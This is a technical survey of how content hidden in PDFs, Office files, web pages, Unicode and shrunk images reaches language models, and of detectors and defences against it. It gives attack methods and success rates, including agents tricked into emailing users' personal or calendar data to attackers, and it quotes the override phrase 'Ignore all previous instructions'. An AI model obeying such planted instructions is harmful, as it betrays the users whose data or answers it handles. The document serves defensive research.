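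PowerPoint stores the coordinates of each text box on a slide but no reading order, so the extractor has to set one. Suppose a council slide shows "2025" above "£40" and "2026" above "£52", in four separate boxes. If someone moves the boxes by a distance too small to notice, an extractor that sorts them by position may output "2025, £52, 2026, £40". The model then receives the wrong price for each year. The earlier definition misses attacks that only reorder text, because M(d) and V(d) contain exactly the same words and subtracting them leaves the hidden set H(d) empty.

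Li built five attacks from these differences, none containing an instruction, and tried them on four chat assistants and four coding agents. An attack succeeded if the answer gave the attacker's version without mentioning a discrepancy. Every system failed on at least one attack, and Google's Gemini failed on all five. The number-format attack succeeded in at least nine of ten trials on all four assistants and three of the four agents. These rates are high partly because the model has no instruction to resist and accurately reports the figure it receives, such as a million.

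Office uses fixed rules to determine most of what it displays, so an extractor could apply the same rules. Li's defence, Prism, uses the file's markup to work out which text is visible and how each value should appear, and passes only the visible content to the model. This takes about half a millisecond per document. When the rules do not settle a case, Prism uses a slower step that draws the page.

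### Fonts

An attacker can also alter the font without moving the words. As in the masked PDFs of 2017, the altered font assigns the wrong shapes to character codes, so a person reads one text and an extractor outputs another. Murray made a simpler version in which the font displayed every character as a blank.

Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, used altered fonts to hide instructions to language models in web pages and PDFs. One set of tests measured how often a model, when a user asked about a document, passed on a company slogan or political opinion hidden in it. The model passed on the slogan in 70 per cent of tests with PDFs and 47 per cent with web pages, and the political opinion in 63 per cent with PDFs and 20 per cent with web pages. The researchers attribute the lower rates for web pages to HTML markup, which surrounds the planted text with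 other material. In separate tests of position, the model passed on a slogan 40 per cent of the time when it was at the top of a document and 20 per cent when it was at the bottom. Repeating the planted text raised the rate from 10 per cent for one copy to as much as 50 per cent for many.

Xiong and colleagues compared six models and found the highest success rates with GPT-4.1, the newest OpenAI model they tested, at 77 per cent for slogans and 80 per cent for political opinions. The older Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet had lower rates. They suggest that better language skills may make a model more vulnerable. That is possible, but six models from two companies differ in many other ways. The samples also look small, since a rate of 46.67 per cent matches 14 successes in 30 and the rates for position are all multiples of ten.

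The other set of tests had more serious consequences. A user mentioned personal details in a chat with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was connected to a Gmail account and had permission to send messages. The user then gave it a document containing a hidden instruction to email those details to the attacker. The attack counted as successful if the email arrived. In 60 tests for each kind of data, a blunt request succeeded 50 per cent of the time for names and 67 per cent for ages, but never for US social security numbers or credit card numbers. Disguising the request as a backup for the user raised the success rate to 20 per cent for social security numbers and 30 per cent for credit card numbers.

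The model also complied more often if the user had already asked it to send a genuine email. The rate rose from 50 to 75 per cent for names and from 30 to 63 per cent for locations. In the researchers' regression, however, only the sensitivity of the data had a clear effect (p = 0.0001). The evidence for an effect of the earlier email (p = 0.18) or the wording of the request (p = 0.76) was much weaker than the researchers imply in their discussion.

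The study reports no comparison with the same text left visible or hidden in another way. Its rates therefore mostly measure how these models responded to planted text, rather than the effect of the font. Once the extractor has output the character codes, the model receives the same sentence it would have received from white letters on a white page. The altered font makes the planted text harder for a human reviewer to detect, because the reviewer sees normal black text instead of an unexplained blank space.

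### Characters with no shape

Unicode's invisible characters include the Tags block, a copy of the ordinary English letters, digits and punctuation that almost no font displays. Security researchers have shown since 2024 that several models can read instructions written in these characters. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) considers a benign use for them, as a mark in an assignment brief that would reveal answers copied from a chatbot.

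Whether a character is visible depends on the program that displays it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet-style CSV file, and found 130 that had no visible effect in any of the three. According to the paper, some of these may still show up as a symbol or a gap in other browsers and editors.

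Invisible characters survive because the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, processes the stored text regardless of how it looks on screen. Computers store each Unicode character as one to four bytes. Many current tokenisers start from those bytes and have a token for each of the 256 possible values, so a character too rare for its own token becomes a short run of byte tokens. No characters are lost, and the model can reproduce the text exactly. The older systems in *Bad Characters* often lost such characters, so they could not have carried a hidden message in this way.

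*Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) examined how tokenisers handle variation selectors, 256 invisible characters that normally choose between alternative forms of the character before them. The tokenisers it tested typically turned each selector into its own fixed block of several tokens. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) gives a simplified example in which zero-width characters between words become separate tokens and also change how the tokeniser divides the surrounding words. A filter that searches for a known sequence of tokens can then miss a command that looks the same on screen.

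A model that receives invisible characters may still be unable to read them. *Reverse CAPTCHA* tested this with 30 trivia questions. Each had a visible correct answer and an invisible instruction to give a different one. Half of the hidden texts used tag characters, one per letter. The others used two zero-width characters as the 0 and 1 of a binary code, with eight characters per letter. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic produced 8,308 answers. An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the hidden word and not the correct one.

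When the models had no tools and no hint that hidden text existed, at most 1.1 per cent of answers gave the hidden word. When the models could run Python code but had no hint, the rate was 0 to 11 per cent. When the system prompt also explained the encoding, the rate reached 98 to 100 per cent for the most susceptible combinations, because the model could write a short program to decode the message.

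The encoding that models followed most often varied by company. With tools and hints, GPT-5.2 followed about 70 per cent of the messages encoded in zero-width characters and almost none of those encoded in tag characters. Claude Opus 4 followed all the tag-character messages and between 48 and 68 per cent of the zero-width ones. Differences between the tokenisers might explain this, although the study did not examine them.

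An attacker who controls only a document cannot add hints to the system prompt, so the rates of 0 to 11 per cent apply to indirect injection. They come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and a newer model might decode more without being told to. Removing the characters before tokenisation would be safer than relying on the model not to decode them, but a filter cannot remove them all because several Indian scripts and many emoji need zero-width joiners to display correctly.

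### Images

Software often shrinks images before passing them to a model. Image-scaling attacks, which once made a classifier label a picture of a sheep as a wolf, can therefore also give a language model a written instruction that appears only after the image is shrunk.

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes image-scaling attacks on Google products, including Gemini's website, Google Assistant on an Android phone and Vertex AI Studio, a tool for developers, and on Genspark, an AI agent from another company. One of the security firm's pictures had no visible lettering at full size, but in the reduced copy the dark areas turned red and black lettering stood out against them.

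The most serious demonstration used Gemini CLI, which runs in a command-line window. A user uploaded a harmless-looking picture, and the instructions in the reduced copy led the agent to send the user's Google Calendar data to an attacker's email address through Zapier, a service that connects applications. This was possible because Gemini CLI showed no preview of the reduced picture and the default settings for the Zapier connection approved every action without asking the user.

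The researchers had to work out which shrinking method each product used, because a picture made for one method may show nothing under another. They submitted checkerboards, circles and other test patterns and studied the distortions in the results. They do not report success rates. They advise developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least to show the user the picture that the model receives. Vertex AI Studio displayed the original, so even a careful user would not have seen the picture that the model received.

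*Chameleon* (2025) repeatedly adjusted its pictures in response to the output of Gemini 2.5 Flash and reported success in 84.5 per cent of cases, compared with 32.1 per cent for pictures prepared without that feedback.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, used a different method and a stricter test. They used an image generator to blend lettering into busy textures such as woven cloth and foliage. They chose 300 pictures before testing and showed them to four commercial models, first at 512 by 512 pixels and then much smaller. They counted a picture as a success only if the model did not report the hidden text at full size but reported it at the smaller size.

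| Size after shrinking | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

The smallest picture keeps about 1.6 per cent of the original's pixels (4,096 of 262,144). Zhao and colleagues chose it as a stress test and do not claim that real products shrink pictures so far. The attack rarely worked at more plausible sizes. The products in the 2025 demonstrations may still be vulnerable despite this result, because Trail of Bits fitted each picture to the exact shrinking method of its target, which Zhao and colleagues did not attempt. Their test compares two answers from a model, and they do not claim that people would overlook the lettering at full size.

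Two agents were also given tasks on web pages containing the pictures. The agent based on Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction in 68 per cent of cases, compared with 37 per cent for the baseline pictures, but took a relevant action in only 4 per cent. The agent based on GPT-4o reported the instruction in 30 per cent of cases and took a relevant action in 3.67 per cent. The baseline pictures produced such actions about 2 per cent of the time, so the hidden text added roughly two percentage points.

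Text in an image can also be full-sized but too faint for people to notice. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) describes an attack that keeps the words faint by limiting how much any pixel can change. In preliminary tests, researchers wrote plainly visible instructions on a picture of a tiger and asked models what it showed. They also asked which words were in the picture, to check whether models that ignored the instructions had read them. Larger models were generally better at both following the instructions and reading the words, and the best open model had 72 billion parameters.

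Text recognition (OCR) software is sometimes more sensitive than the eye. Murray found that Tesseract, a common OCR program, could read white letters one step darker than their white background. But OCR may also miss pale text on a pale background, so *SnapGuard* (2026), a defence for agents that work from screenshots, reverses the contrast of a screenshot before running OCR. A person, an OCR program and a model may therefore each need a different amount of contrast to detect text.

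### Reading the text, the picture or both

A pipeline that works from an image of the page excludes most of the hidden content described here, but it admits a few things that a text extractor would leave out:

| Content | Text extraction | Image of the page |
|---|---|---|
| White, zero-size or undrawn text | usually admits it | excludes it |
| Text outside the page | depends on the extractor | excludes it |
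| Altered font | admits the character codes | admits the shapes a person sees |
| Invisible Unicode characters | admits them unless a filter removes them | excludes them |
| Spreadsheet number format | often gives the stored value | gives the displayed value |
| Nearly white text | admits it | depends on the OCR program or model |
| Lettering that appears when a picture shrinks | excludes it | admits it if the software shrinks the picture in the right way |

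Most systems still extract text, mainly because of cost. For Office documents, Li estimates that extraction is about a hundred times cheaper than drawing the pages and having a model read the images. Extraction also keeps table structure and makes a document easier to search. An image omits anything not shown on the screen, including picture descriptions and link addresses that an assistant may need, and reading it can introduce errors.

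Using both might seem the safest choice, but giving a model both versions does not remove anything. Let T(d) be the content from text extraction and I(d) the content from the image. If the model receives everything in either, then

H(d) = (T(d) \ V(d)) ∪ (I(d) \ V(d))

and the hidden content from each route gets in. A combined pipeline becomes safer only if something compares the two versions and acts on the differences. A filter on the extracted text is not a substitute, even a good one. Sinha and Chavan (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Floats*, found that planted content can pass text filters when a file carries it as numbers that trusted software later converts.

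Many products feed content to the model by more than one route. According to Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, Anthropic's browser agent had separate tools for reading a page's structure, reading its plain text and taking screenshots. It used the plain-text tool for articles and screenshots for complicated applications such as Google Docs. White text on a page could therefore reach the model on one visit and not on the next, depending on which tool the agent chose.

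How a system reads a file can also depend on the file type. Promptfoo lists Gemini among the systems that read PDF pages as images and so never receive zero-size text. Yet Gemini was the only assistant in Li's tests misled by all five Office attacks, which rely on text extraction. The two sources date from different years, and Google may have changed its software in between, but a company could easily use both methods at once. In that case, an assistant that ignores hidden text in a PDF might still read it in a spreadsheet.

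## Finding hidden content by comparing the two views of a file

A program with both a file's extracted text and an image of the page can look for words that appear only in the text. On the council's page, it would find "There is no charge for this service", whichever style rule hid the sentence.

### What extraction discards

Most defences against prompt injection work on extracted text, according to Thienpreecha and Subramanian. Some are classifiers, models that score how closely a passage resembles an attack. Meta released one called PromptGuard to detect prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules).

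A classifier that runs after extraction cannot use a word's position, colour or render mode, because extraction from a PDF usually discards them. Suppose a handout on AI security prints "Ignore all previous instructions" in black as an example, and someone makes a copy in which that sentence is white. Extraction produces the same text from both files, so any classifier c that reads only the text must give them the same score:

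M(handout) = M(copy), so c(M(handout)) = c(M(copy))

Because the text no longer contains the difference between the two files, a classifier will flag both or clear both at any threshold, and more training cannot help. Murray notes that his own paper quotes many real prompts in plain view, so a text classifier would probably flag it by mistake. Such classifiers can still catch visible attacks, but they cannot determine whether the text was hidden.

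### PhantomLint

Murray's detector, PhantomLint, uses text classification only as a first step. It processes a PDF or web page as follows:

1. Extract the text in small blocks and search each block for passages that resemble instructions to a model.
2. If a block contains one, find the smallest area of the page that the block occupies and draw that area as an image.
3. Run OCR on the image.
4. List the words that are in the extracted block but not in the OCR output.
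5. Report any suspicious passage that overlaps with those words.

If S(b) is the suspicious text in block b and O(b) is the OCR output, the program reports

S(b) ∩ (M(b) \ O(b))

The part in brackets is the earlier definition of hidden content, with OCR in place of a person's view. The area has to be small because the same words may be visible elsewhere on the page, and a comparison with the whole page could match a hidden sentence to the visible copy and fail to flag it.

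For the first step, a small language model compares each stretch of text with ten stock phrases, such as "ignore all previous instructions" and "this candidate is well qualified". Before extracting text from a PDF, PhantomLint enlarges the page boundaries and switches on hidden layers so that its extraction library does not skip text in either place. It also blurs low-contrast areas before OCR, because OCR can otherwise read letters too faint for people to notice.

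The comparison does not depend on how the text was hidden. Murray hid a prompt in each of 26 test files, using nine methods that ranged from white text to altered fonts, and PhantomLint found the prompt in every one. He then ran PhantomLint on 3,376 real documents.

Murray confirmed by hand that 119 of the real documents contained prompts. The prompt was hidden in 113 of them, mostly CVs and research preprints, and visible in the other six. PhantomLint flagged all 113 and none of the six. However, Murray found most of these files by searching Google for known phrases, some of which are also on PhantomLint's list. The sample was therefore unlikely to include instructions in unusual wording, so the perfect score is weak evidence that PhantomLint would detect them. The 113 detections also include any that covered only part of the hidden prompt.

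The other 3,257 documents were papers accepted by ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. PhantomLint flagged three of them, all wrongly, which gives the published false-positive rate of about 0.092 per cent. OCR had misread text near non-English letters in two papers and very small print in the third. The rate is imprecise because it is based on only three errors, and its 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 0.02 to 0.27 per cent.

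Murray chose these papers because the organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted work, but PhantomLint found no genuine ones. The evaluation does not show whether the papers' authors removed the prompts before publication or the program missed them.

PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop, or about 62 hours for all the papers. The 119 other files, many of them short CVs, took 44 seconds each. This is slow even though OCR runs only on suspicious blocks.

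That shortcut also causes the program's main weakness. The council's hidden sentence resembles none of the ten phrases, so PhantomLint would probably never run OCR on that part of the page. On web pages it examines only text nodes, so it would also miss an instruction in a comment or a picture's alt text.

In *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It*, Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) proposed comparing the extracted text of every block with the OCR text, and rejecting a file if the mismatch is large enough, even without other evidence. In their test, combining this comparison with a search for instruction-like text correctly sorted ten altered papers and ten clean ones. However, a method that wrongly flags 20 per cent of clean papers would still flag none out of ten about one time in nine.

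PhantomLint compares words, so it would also miss attacks that only reorder text, as on the council's slide. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) describes a PDF equivalent, where a person reads six items across two columns as A, B, C, D, E, F. The file stores the left column first, so some extractors output A, C, E, B, D, F.

Liu and Ming catalogued 25 kinds of mismatch between a PDF's page and its extracted text. Each of the seven commercial services they tested was exposed to between 12 and 21 of them. The safety filters they tested covered only some kinds of hidden text. Their scanner responded to all 25 kinds, but they tested it on their own benchmark.

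A comparison that took order into account would catch the two-column page, but it would also flag many legitimate files. The checking version of Prism, Li's defence for Office files, ignores changes in the order of whole lines because people often don't add the text on a slide in the order it is read. Li acknowledges that this lets some reordering attacks through.

### CrackedPDFs

Thienpreecha and Subramanian's 9,774 PDFs with hidden instructions are part of CrackedPDFs, a larger collection they built to test whether a detector can find such instructions before extraction discards a file's structure. The collection has 29,322 files, derived from 4,983 base documents. The other 19,548 files are harmless and include matched controls, each made from the same base document as an injected file. Without these controls, if the generator happened to put attacks more often in invoices with wide margins,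 a detector might learn to associate those invoices with attacks.

The researchers kept all versions of a base document on the same side of the split between training and test files. The test set had 973 injected files and 1,946 harmless ones. They measured performance mainly by the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flagged files that really contain an injection) and recall R (the share of injected files that the detector flags):

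F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The main detector is a hybrid that uses the extracted text and structural features, such as off-page coordinates and invisible render modes. It flagged 971 of the 973 injected files and wrongly flagged 78 harmless ones, which gives a precision of 0.926 (971/1,049), a recall of 0.998 and an F1 score of 0.960.

| Detector | Evidence used | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | extracted text | 0.390 |
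| Logistic regression | PDF structure | 0.502 |
| Rule baseline | fixed rules | 0.623 |
| XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees | PDF structure | 0.651 |
| Hybrid | PDF structure and cleaned text | 0.960 |
| TF-IDF, a method that weights distinctive words | extracted text | 1.000 |

PromptGuard's recall was 0.252, so it missed about three quarters of the injected files. The example of the two handouts explains why a text classifier would confuse visible and hidden instructions, but not why it would overlook instructions altogether. Perhaps the hidden texts, which were written as policies, looked more ordinary than the attacks PromptGuard was trained to detect.

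The TF-IDF model's perfect score is misleading. The program that inserted the attacks wrapped each one in a fixed marker so that the researchers could check it was there. When they audited the model, they found these markers and other artificial phrases among the words it weighted most heavily. The model had learned to recognise the program's output, and a real attacker would have no reason to include the markers.

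The researchers removed the known markers from the text before training the hybrid, and the audit found no trace of them in the model. When they retrained the hybrid with randomly shuffled labels, its F1 score fell to 0.500 and its ability to rank injected files above harmless ones fell to chance, as expected if the original result came from real differences between the files.

The hybrid scored the injected file higher than its control in all 973 matched pairs. But a working detector needs a fixed threshold, and with one, the hybrid classified 95.9 per cent of the paired files correctly. The counts suggest that these pairs are the matched files from the test set. If so, the hybrid made 79 or 80 errors on them. Only two were missed attacks, so at least 77 of the 78 false positives were matched controls. The false-positive rate would then be about 8 per cent on the controls and close to zero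 on the other harmless files.

The hybrid also performed poorly on some kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of its training. For hidden acrostics, which spell out a message in initial letters, it ranked the injected file above its control in only 42.4 per cent of pairs, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian do not claim that the detector would work broadly on real documents. All the files came from the same fourteen templates, and one program inserted all the attacks. The collection has no scans, and no attacker tried to evade the detector. The audits are a strength, but they can find only the shortcuts their designers thought to check for. The hybrid might still depend on wording that is common in these attacks and rare elsewhere.

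### How many flags are false

A low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. If p is the share of files with a hidden prompt, s the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then the share of flags that are false is

f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + sp]

Suppose a company checks 100,000 files and one in 1,000 contains a hidden prompt, so 100 files are injected and 99,900 are harmless. At its published false-positive rate, PhantomLint would flag 92 of the harmless files. Its detection rate on arbitrary hidden prompts is unknown, but at an assumed 90 per cent it would also flag 90 of the injected files. The company would then have 182 flags to check, and just over half would be false.

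| Detector | Assumed prevalence | Detection rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhantomLint | 1 in 1,000 | 90% (assumed) | 90 | 92 | 51% |
| PhantomLint | 1 in 10,000 | 90% (assumed) | 9 | 92 | 91% |
| CrackedPDFs hybrid | 1 in 1,000 | 99.8% (measured) | 100 | 4,004 | 98% |

At five minutes per flag, a reviewer would need about 15 hours for the first row and 342 hours for the third. The third row uses the hybrid's overall false-positive rate of 4 per cent (78 of 1,946 harmless files). Half of the 1,946 files appear to be matched controls. The rate would be much lower on files like the unmatched ones, but neither group came from a real company's inbox.

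PhantomLint's rate is just as specific to its source, since it comes entirely from conference papers. At the upper end of the rate's confidence interval, the first row would have about 270 false flags instead of 92. At 68 seconds per file, one laptop would take 79 days to check 100,000 files, though a company could divide the work among many machines.

### Legitimate hidden text

A detector that flagged everything people do not see would produce far more false positives. Li examined 2,229 real Office files from a research archive and government data portals, and found speaker notes in 71 per cent of the presentations, hidden text in 7 per cent of the Word documents and hidden sheets in 6 per cent of the spreadsheets.

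Liu and Ming explain that PDFs keep drawing and text extraction separate by design. A font can include a table that gives the letter for each character code, and a passage can carry replacement text. These features support searching, copying and screen readers. An attacker can use them to make the extracted text differ from what the page shows, but ordinary PDFs contain them too.

Scanned documents show why comparing content is better than looking for hiding methods. A rule that flags invisible letters would flag every scan with a searchable text layer. A comparison with OCR should find that most of the text matches, because the picture contains the same words as the layer. It would still find a mismatch if the scanning software had misread "£52" as "£S2", but PhantomLint would usually ignore that error because it reports mismatches only in suspicious passages.

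Alt text and screen-reader labels are harder to handle because they often have no visible equivalent. A comparison that covers them will report a harmless description such as "Bar chart of recycling rates by ward" as hidden, so the detector needs another way to decide whether the text is harmful. Judging the wording, as PhantomLint does, avoids most false alarms but misses false statements that contain no instruction. Exempting all alt text would let attackers hide content there undetected.

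The meaning of "false positive" depends on what the detector is supposed to find. When Li ran Prism's checker on 193 harmless Office files, it flagged five, or 2.6 per cent. Several contained a real mismatch, such as text beyond the edge of a slide. Li counted them as false positives because none was an attack, but a company that wanted to find every mismatch would count them as correct.

### Removing hidden text

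A company can avoid judging each flag by removing hidden content from every file, or by giving the model an image of the page. These defences would treat the contents of a page like the council's differently:

| Defence | Off-screen price | Harmless alt text | Visible planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhantomLint | probably misses it | leaves it | does not report it |
| Removal of hidden text | removes it | removes it, unless exempt | leaves it |
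| Image of the original page | excludes it | excludes it | includes it |
| Extracted text redrawn as an image | includes it | includes it if extraction did | includes it, but models follow it less often |

Removing hidden text works on the off-screen price because the sentence does not have to look like an attack to be removed. *ResumeShield* (2026), a defence for software that screens job applications, first discards everything that a browser would not draw. It then deletes invisible formatting characters and replaces lookalike letters with Latin ones. Next, it replaces passages that match a list of instruction patterns with a marker, so that a reviewer can tell something is missing. The character changes could damage honest applications, for example by altering a name written in Greek.

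Systems that search a collection of documents should clean each page before dividing it into passages, because a retrieved passage may no longer include the style rules that hid some of its text. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for such systems, includes an optional cleaning step at this point.

Prism's rules for Office files depend on context, removing white text only if the page is also white. Li tested Prism on 28 more attack files with different wording, values and hiding places. Three models gave the attacker's version in all 84 answers based on ordinary extraction, and in none of the 84 based on Prism's output.

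The fast, rule-based part of Prism does not cover PowerPoint content or the text in Excel charts, and it missed letters half a point high. A slower step renders the document with two different programs and compares the results. This takes about 12 seconds, roughly 24,000 times as long as applying the rules. About 21 per cent of the Word documents and nearly all the presentations in Li's collection would need this step. If the results differ, Prism reports the ambiguity instead of choosing a version.

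Removal also discards hidden text that the user wants. For example, an assistant can't shorten a presenter's speaker notes if they have been removed. The designer could make an exception for notes, but an attacker could then hide instructions in them.

### Giving the model an image of the page

An image of the original page excludes most hidden text without needing a rule for each hiding method. In Li's tests of Notion, a document application that lets users choose the model, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered from extracted text alone and failed every trial of all five Office attacks. Grok 4.6 also had a vision model read an image of the document, and it failed none. GLM-5.3 used a vision model for only one of the five attacks, which was the only one it resisted. Since the language model was the same in all five, the image probably explains why GLM-5.3 resisted that attack.

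However, a service may not use images consistently. Liu and Ming found one web service that showed no sign of using a PDF's extracted text when the file was short but used it for longer files. A test with a two-page document would have wrongly suggested that the service was safe from hidden text.

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) uses images for a different purpose, to make instructions less persuasive. Models are less likely to follow instructions that arrive in an image, so the paper's defence, Pictionary, takes text that has already been extracted and redraws it in black on white. If the extracted text contains the council's hidden sentence, that sentence becomes as legible as the real price.

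The researchers tested ten models with fixed attacks. In one benchmark, an attack succeeded if a document made the model call a forbidden function. Redrawing the text reduced the attack success rate from 75 per cent to zero for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 100 to 64.3 per cent for Grok 4.3. The researchers then pooled attacks from two automated methods and 144 hours of work by human experts, and tried them all on agents doing banking tasks, counting a case as a success if any attack worked. The rate fell from 97.6 to 9.5 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 100 to 97.8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

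Pictionary had little effect on customer-service tasks, but two of three models' success rates on programming problems fell by 9 or 10 percentage points. A code edit has to match the existing file exactly, so one misread character can ruin it. Redrawing at most doubled the measured cost.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, found that protection also depends on the kind of instruction planted. They gave six models the same 191 documents as text and as images. When the instruction was to add a marker to the answer, Qwen3-VL-8B obeyed 73.8 per cent of the time with text and 5.0 per cent with images. When the instruction was to replace the whole answer with a fixed phrase, the model obeyed 98.7 per cent of the time with text and 78.0 per cent with images. Larger type made the image attacks more successful. When the researchers allowed up to eight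 attempts with different wording, Qwen's protection against added markers almost disappeared.

Using images instead of text also made some answers worse. On questions that required combining two passages, Qwen's score with images was only 62 per cent of its score with text, although three of the other five models showed no loss.

Using OCR to turn an image of the page back into text keeps most hidden content out, but loses much of the protection against visible instructions that comes from having the model read the image directly. In a test on 89 documents, Qwen obeyed planted instructions 1.1 per cent of the time when it read the images and 41.8 per cent of the time when it received their OCR text, despite the recognition errors.

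## Why models follow instructions that arrive as data

Suppose an instruction hidden in the council's page gets past every check, and it is written to make any assistant reading the page say that garden-waste collection is free. The model receives this instruction in the same sequence of tokens as the resident's question. Whether she gets the right price depends on how much weight the model gives to a command inside a fetched page.

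### One sequence for everything

A model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Conventional models have only one embedding per token, as Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) note in *ASIDE*, so the word "tell" starts with the same numbers whether it comes from the resident or from the page. The model's layers then update these numbers using information from earlier tokens. The model has to use that context to distinguish the resident's commands from the page's.

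Role labels are also part of the context. The program around the model labels the page as tool output by putting marker tokens, called tags, before and after it, but no tag marks text as hidden. A tool tag has only the influence that training has given it, whereas a processor can mark a region of memory as data so that nothing stored there runs as code.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trace the tags to a formatting habit. An early language model given "What is 1+1?" might have replied "What is 2+2?", continuing the text as if it were a list of exercises. People got answers by writing "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it, which made an answer the most likely continuation. Developers later replaced those words with special tokens that the software inserts, and added more roles as needed. The tags now have to show both who wrote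 a piece of text and how much authority it has.

### How models learn to act on requests

A model trained only on ordinary text may continue a request instead of answering it. Developers change this through instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with suitable responses. Requests can appear anywhere in a chat. One user may write "translate this" above a pasted letter, another may write it below, and the company's system prompt contains its own instructions. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) gives this as part of the reason that models don't firmly separate instructions from data. Training a model to follow requests in any position probably also makes it more likely to follow one in a web page.

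Developers also train models to rank the system prompt above the user and to treat tool output as information. But models learn that ranking from examples too, so it is a tendency that the right wording may overcome.

The separation between instructions and data can fail without an attacker. Zverev and colleagues set up Microsoft's Phi-3-medium as an email client, with instructions to summarise messages and never to act on requests inside them. One message, from a colleague called Daniel, asked the recipient to confirm receipt, and the model produced a command to send the confirmation. Daniel's request was genuine, but he addressed it to a person, and the user had asked only for a summary.

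### Measuring the separation

Zverev and colleagues proposed a way to measure how well a model keeps instructions and data apart. They treat the model as a function g with two inputs, an instruction s and some data d, whose output is a probability distribution over answers. They then take a probe x, a short extra task, and compare what happens when it comes with the data and when it comes with the instruction:

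sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

Here D measures how far apart two distributions are, and E is the average over many test cases. If a system joined its two inputs into one string, both versions would become s + x + d and the score would be zero. A model that carried out the probe only when it came with the instruction would give very different answers to the two versions, so its score would be high.

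Nobody can list every possible answer with its probability, so for real models the researchers look for a telltale word, which they call a witness. In one test, the model has to judge whether a sentence about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks for the name of a group of crows. The word "murder" is very unlikely to appear unless the model has answered the probe. Let a be the number of cases in which the witness appears when the probe is with the instruction. Let b be the number of those cases in which it also appears when the probe is with the data. The practical version of the measure, usually called the SEP score after the researchers' dataset, is

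SEP = (a − b) / a

Suppose a tester runs 100 cases. With the probe among the instructions, the witness appears in 80 answers. With the probe in the data, it still appears in 56 of those 80. The score is (80 − 56) / 80, or 30 per cent. The score excludes the 20 cases in which the model never answered the probe, so a weak model gets no credit for ignoring a question it could not answer anyway. The researchers report the 80 per cent separately as a measure of usefulness.

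The researchers tested nine models on 9,160 cases. Four of the nine answered the question about crows when it was in the data. Scores ranged from 13.3 per cent for Phi-3-mini to 73.2 per cent for Gemma-2B, a small Google model. GPT-4 scored 20.8 per cent, well below the older GPT-3.5 at 56.6 per cent. The researchers suggest that more capable models tend to do both tasks because they can manage both at once.

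These models date from 2024 or earlier, and even for them the scores may exaggerate the problem. None of the models had a separate channel for data, so the researchers put the instruction in the system prompt and the data in the user's message. Developers train models to answer users, and a model that answered a question in a user's message was partly doing its job. When the prompt told GPT-4 explicitly which block was data, its score rose to 95.3 per cent, although it still carried out hundreds of probes. A SEP score therefore describes a model together with its prompt. (GPT-4 had also helped to generate the test cases, which may have given it an advantage.)

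The probes are harmless, so the score is not an attack success rate either. A model might answer a trivia question it finds in a web page and still refuse to email a stranger. The score also measures only behaviour. If a model obeys the command in the council's page, it may have processed the command as if it came from the resident, or it may have distinguished the two sources and obeyed anyway. Finding out which happened requires measurements from inside the model.

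### Role confusion

Ye and colleagues took such measurements. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. The researchers trained classifiers, which they call role probes, to estimate a token's role from its hidden state h. (These have nothing to do with the probe questions in the SEP test.) There were five roles: system, user, assistant, tool and reasoning. The last is the working that many recent models write before they answer, inside tags of its own. For each role r, the probe has a list of weights w and a constant b, and it computes

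P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_k exp(w_k · h + b_k)

where the sum runs over all the roles. The researchers call the result for the user role "Userness" and the result for reasoning "CoTness", after "chain of thought".

To train these probes, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and made five copies of each passage, one in each kind of tag. Real conversations would make poor training data because text in user tags tends to consist of questions, and text in reasoning tags tends to sound like someone thinking aloud. A probe trained on them might learn to recognise questions rather than the tags.

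If one passage is about tomatoes, the word "tomato" appears equally often under all five labels, so a probe that relied on it would be right one time in five, no better than guessing. The copies differ only in how the tags affect the hidden states of the words between them. The researchers left the tags' own hidden states out of the training data. They also added filler text so that a word's position would not reveal its role.

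They first applied the probes to a single conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning scored 85 per cent for CoTness on average, while the user's questions scored 3 per cent and the answers 5 per cent. When they removed every tag, the reasoning still scored 83 per cent. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning scored 85 per cent for CoTness and 2 per cent for Userness. If tags determined the role, the CoTness score should have fallen sharply in both cases.

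A larger test more closely resembled indirect prompt injection. The researchers took 200 conversations, kept the messages that people had written, and measured their Userness first in user tags and then in tool tags.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | "Tool" score in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
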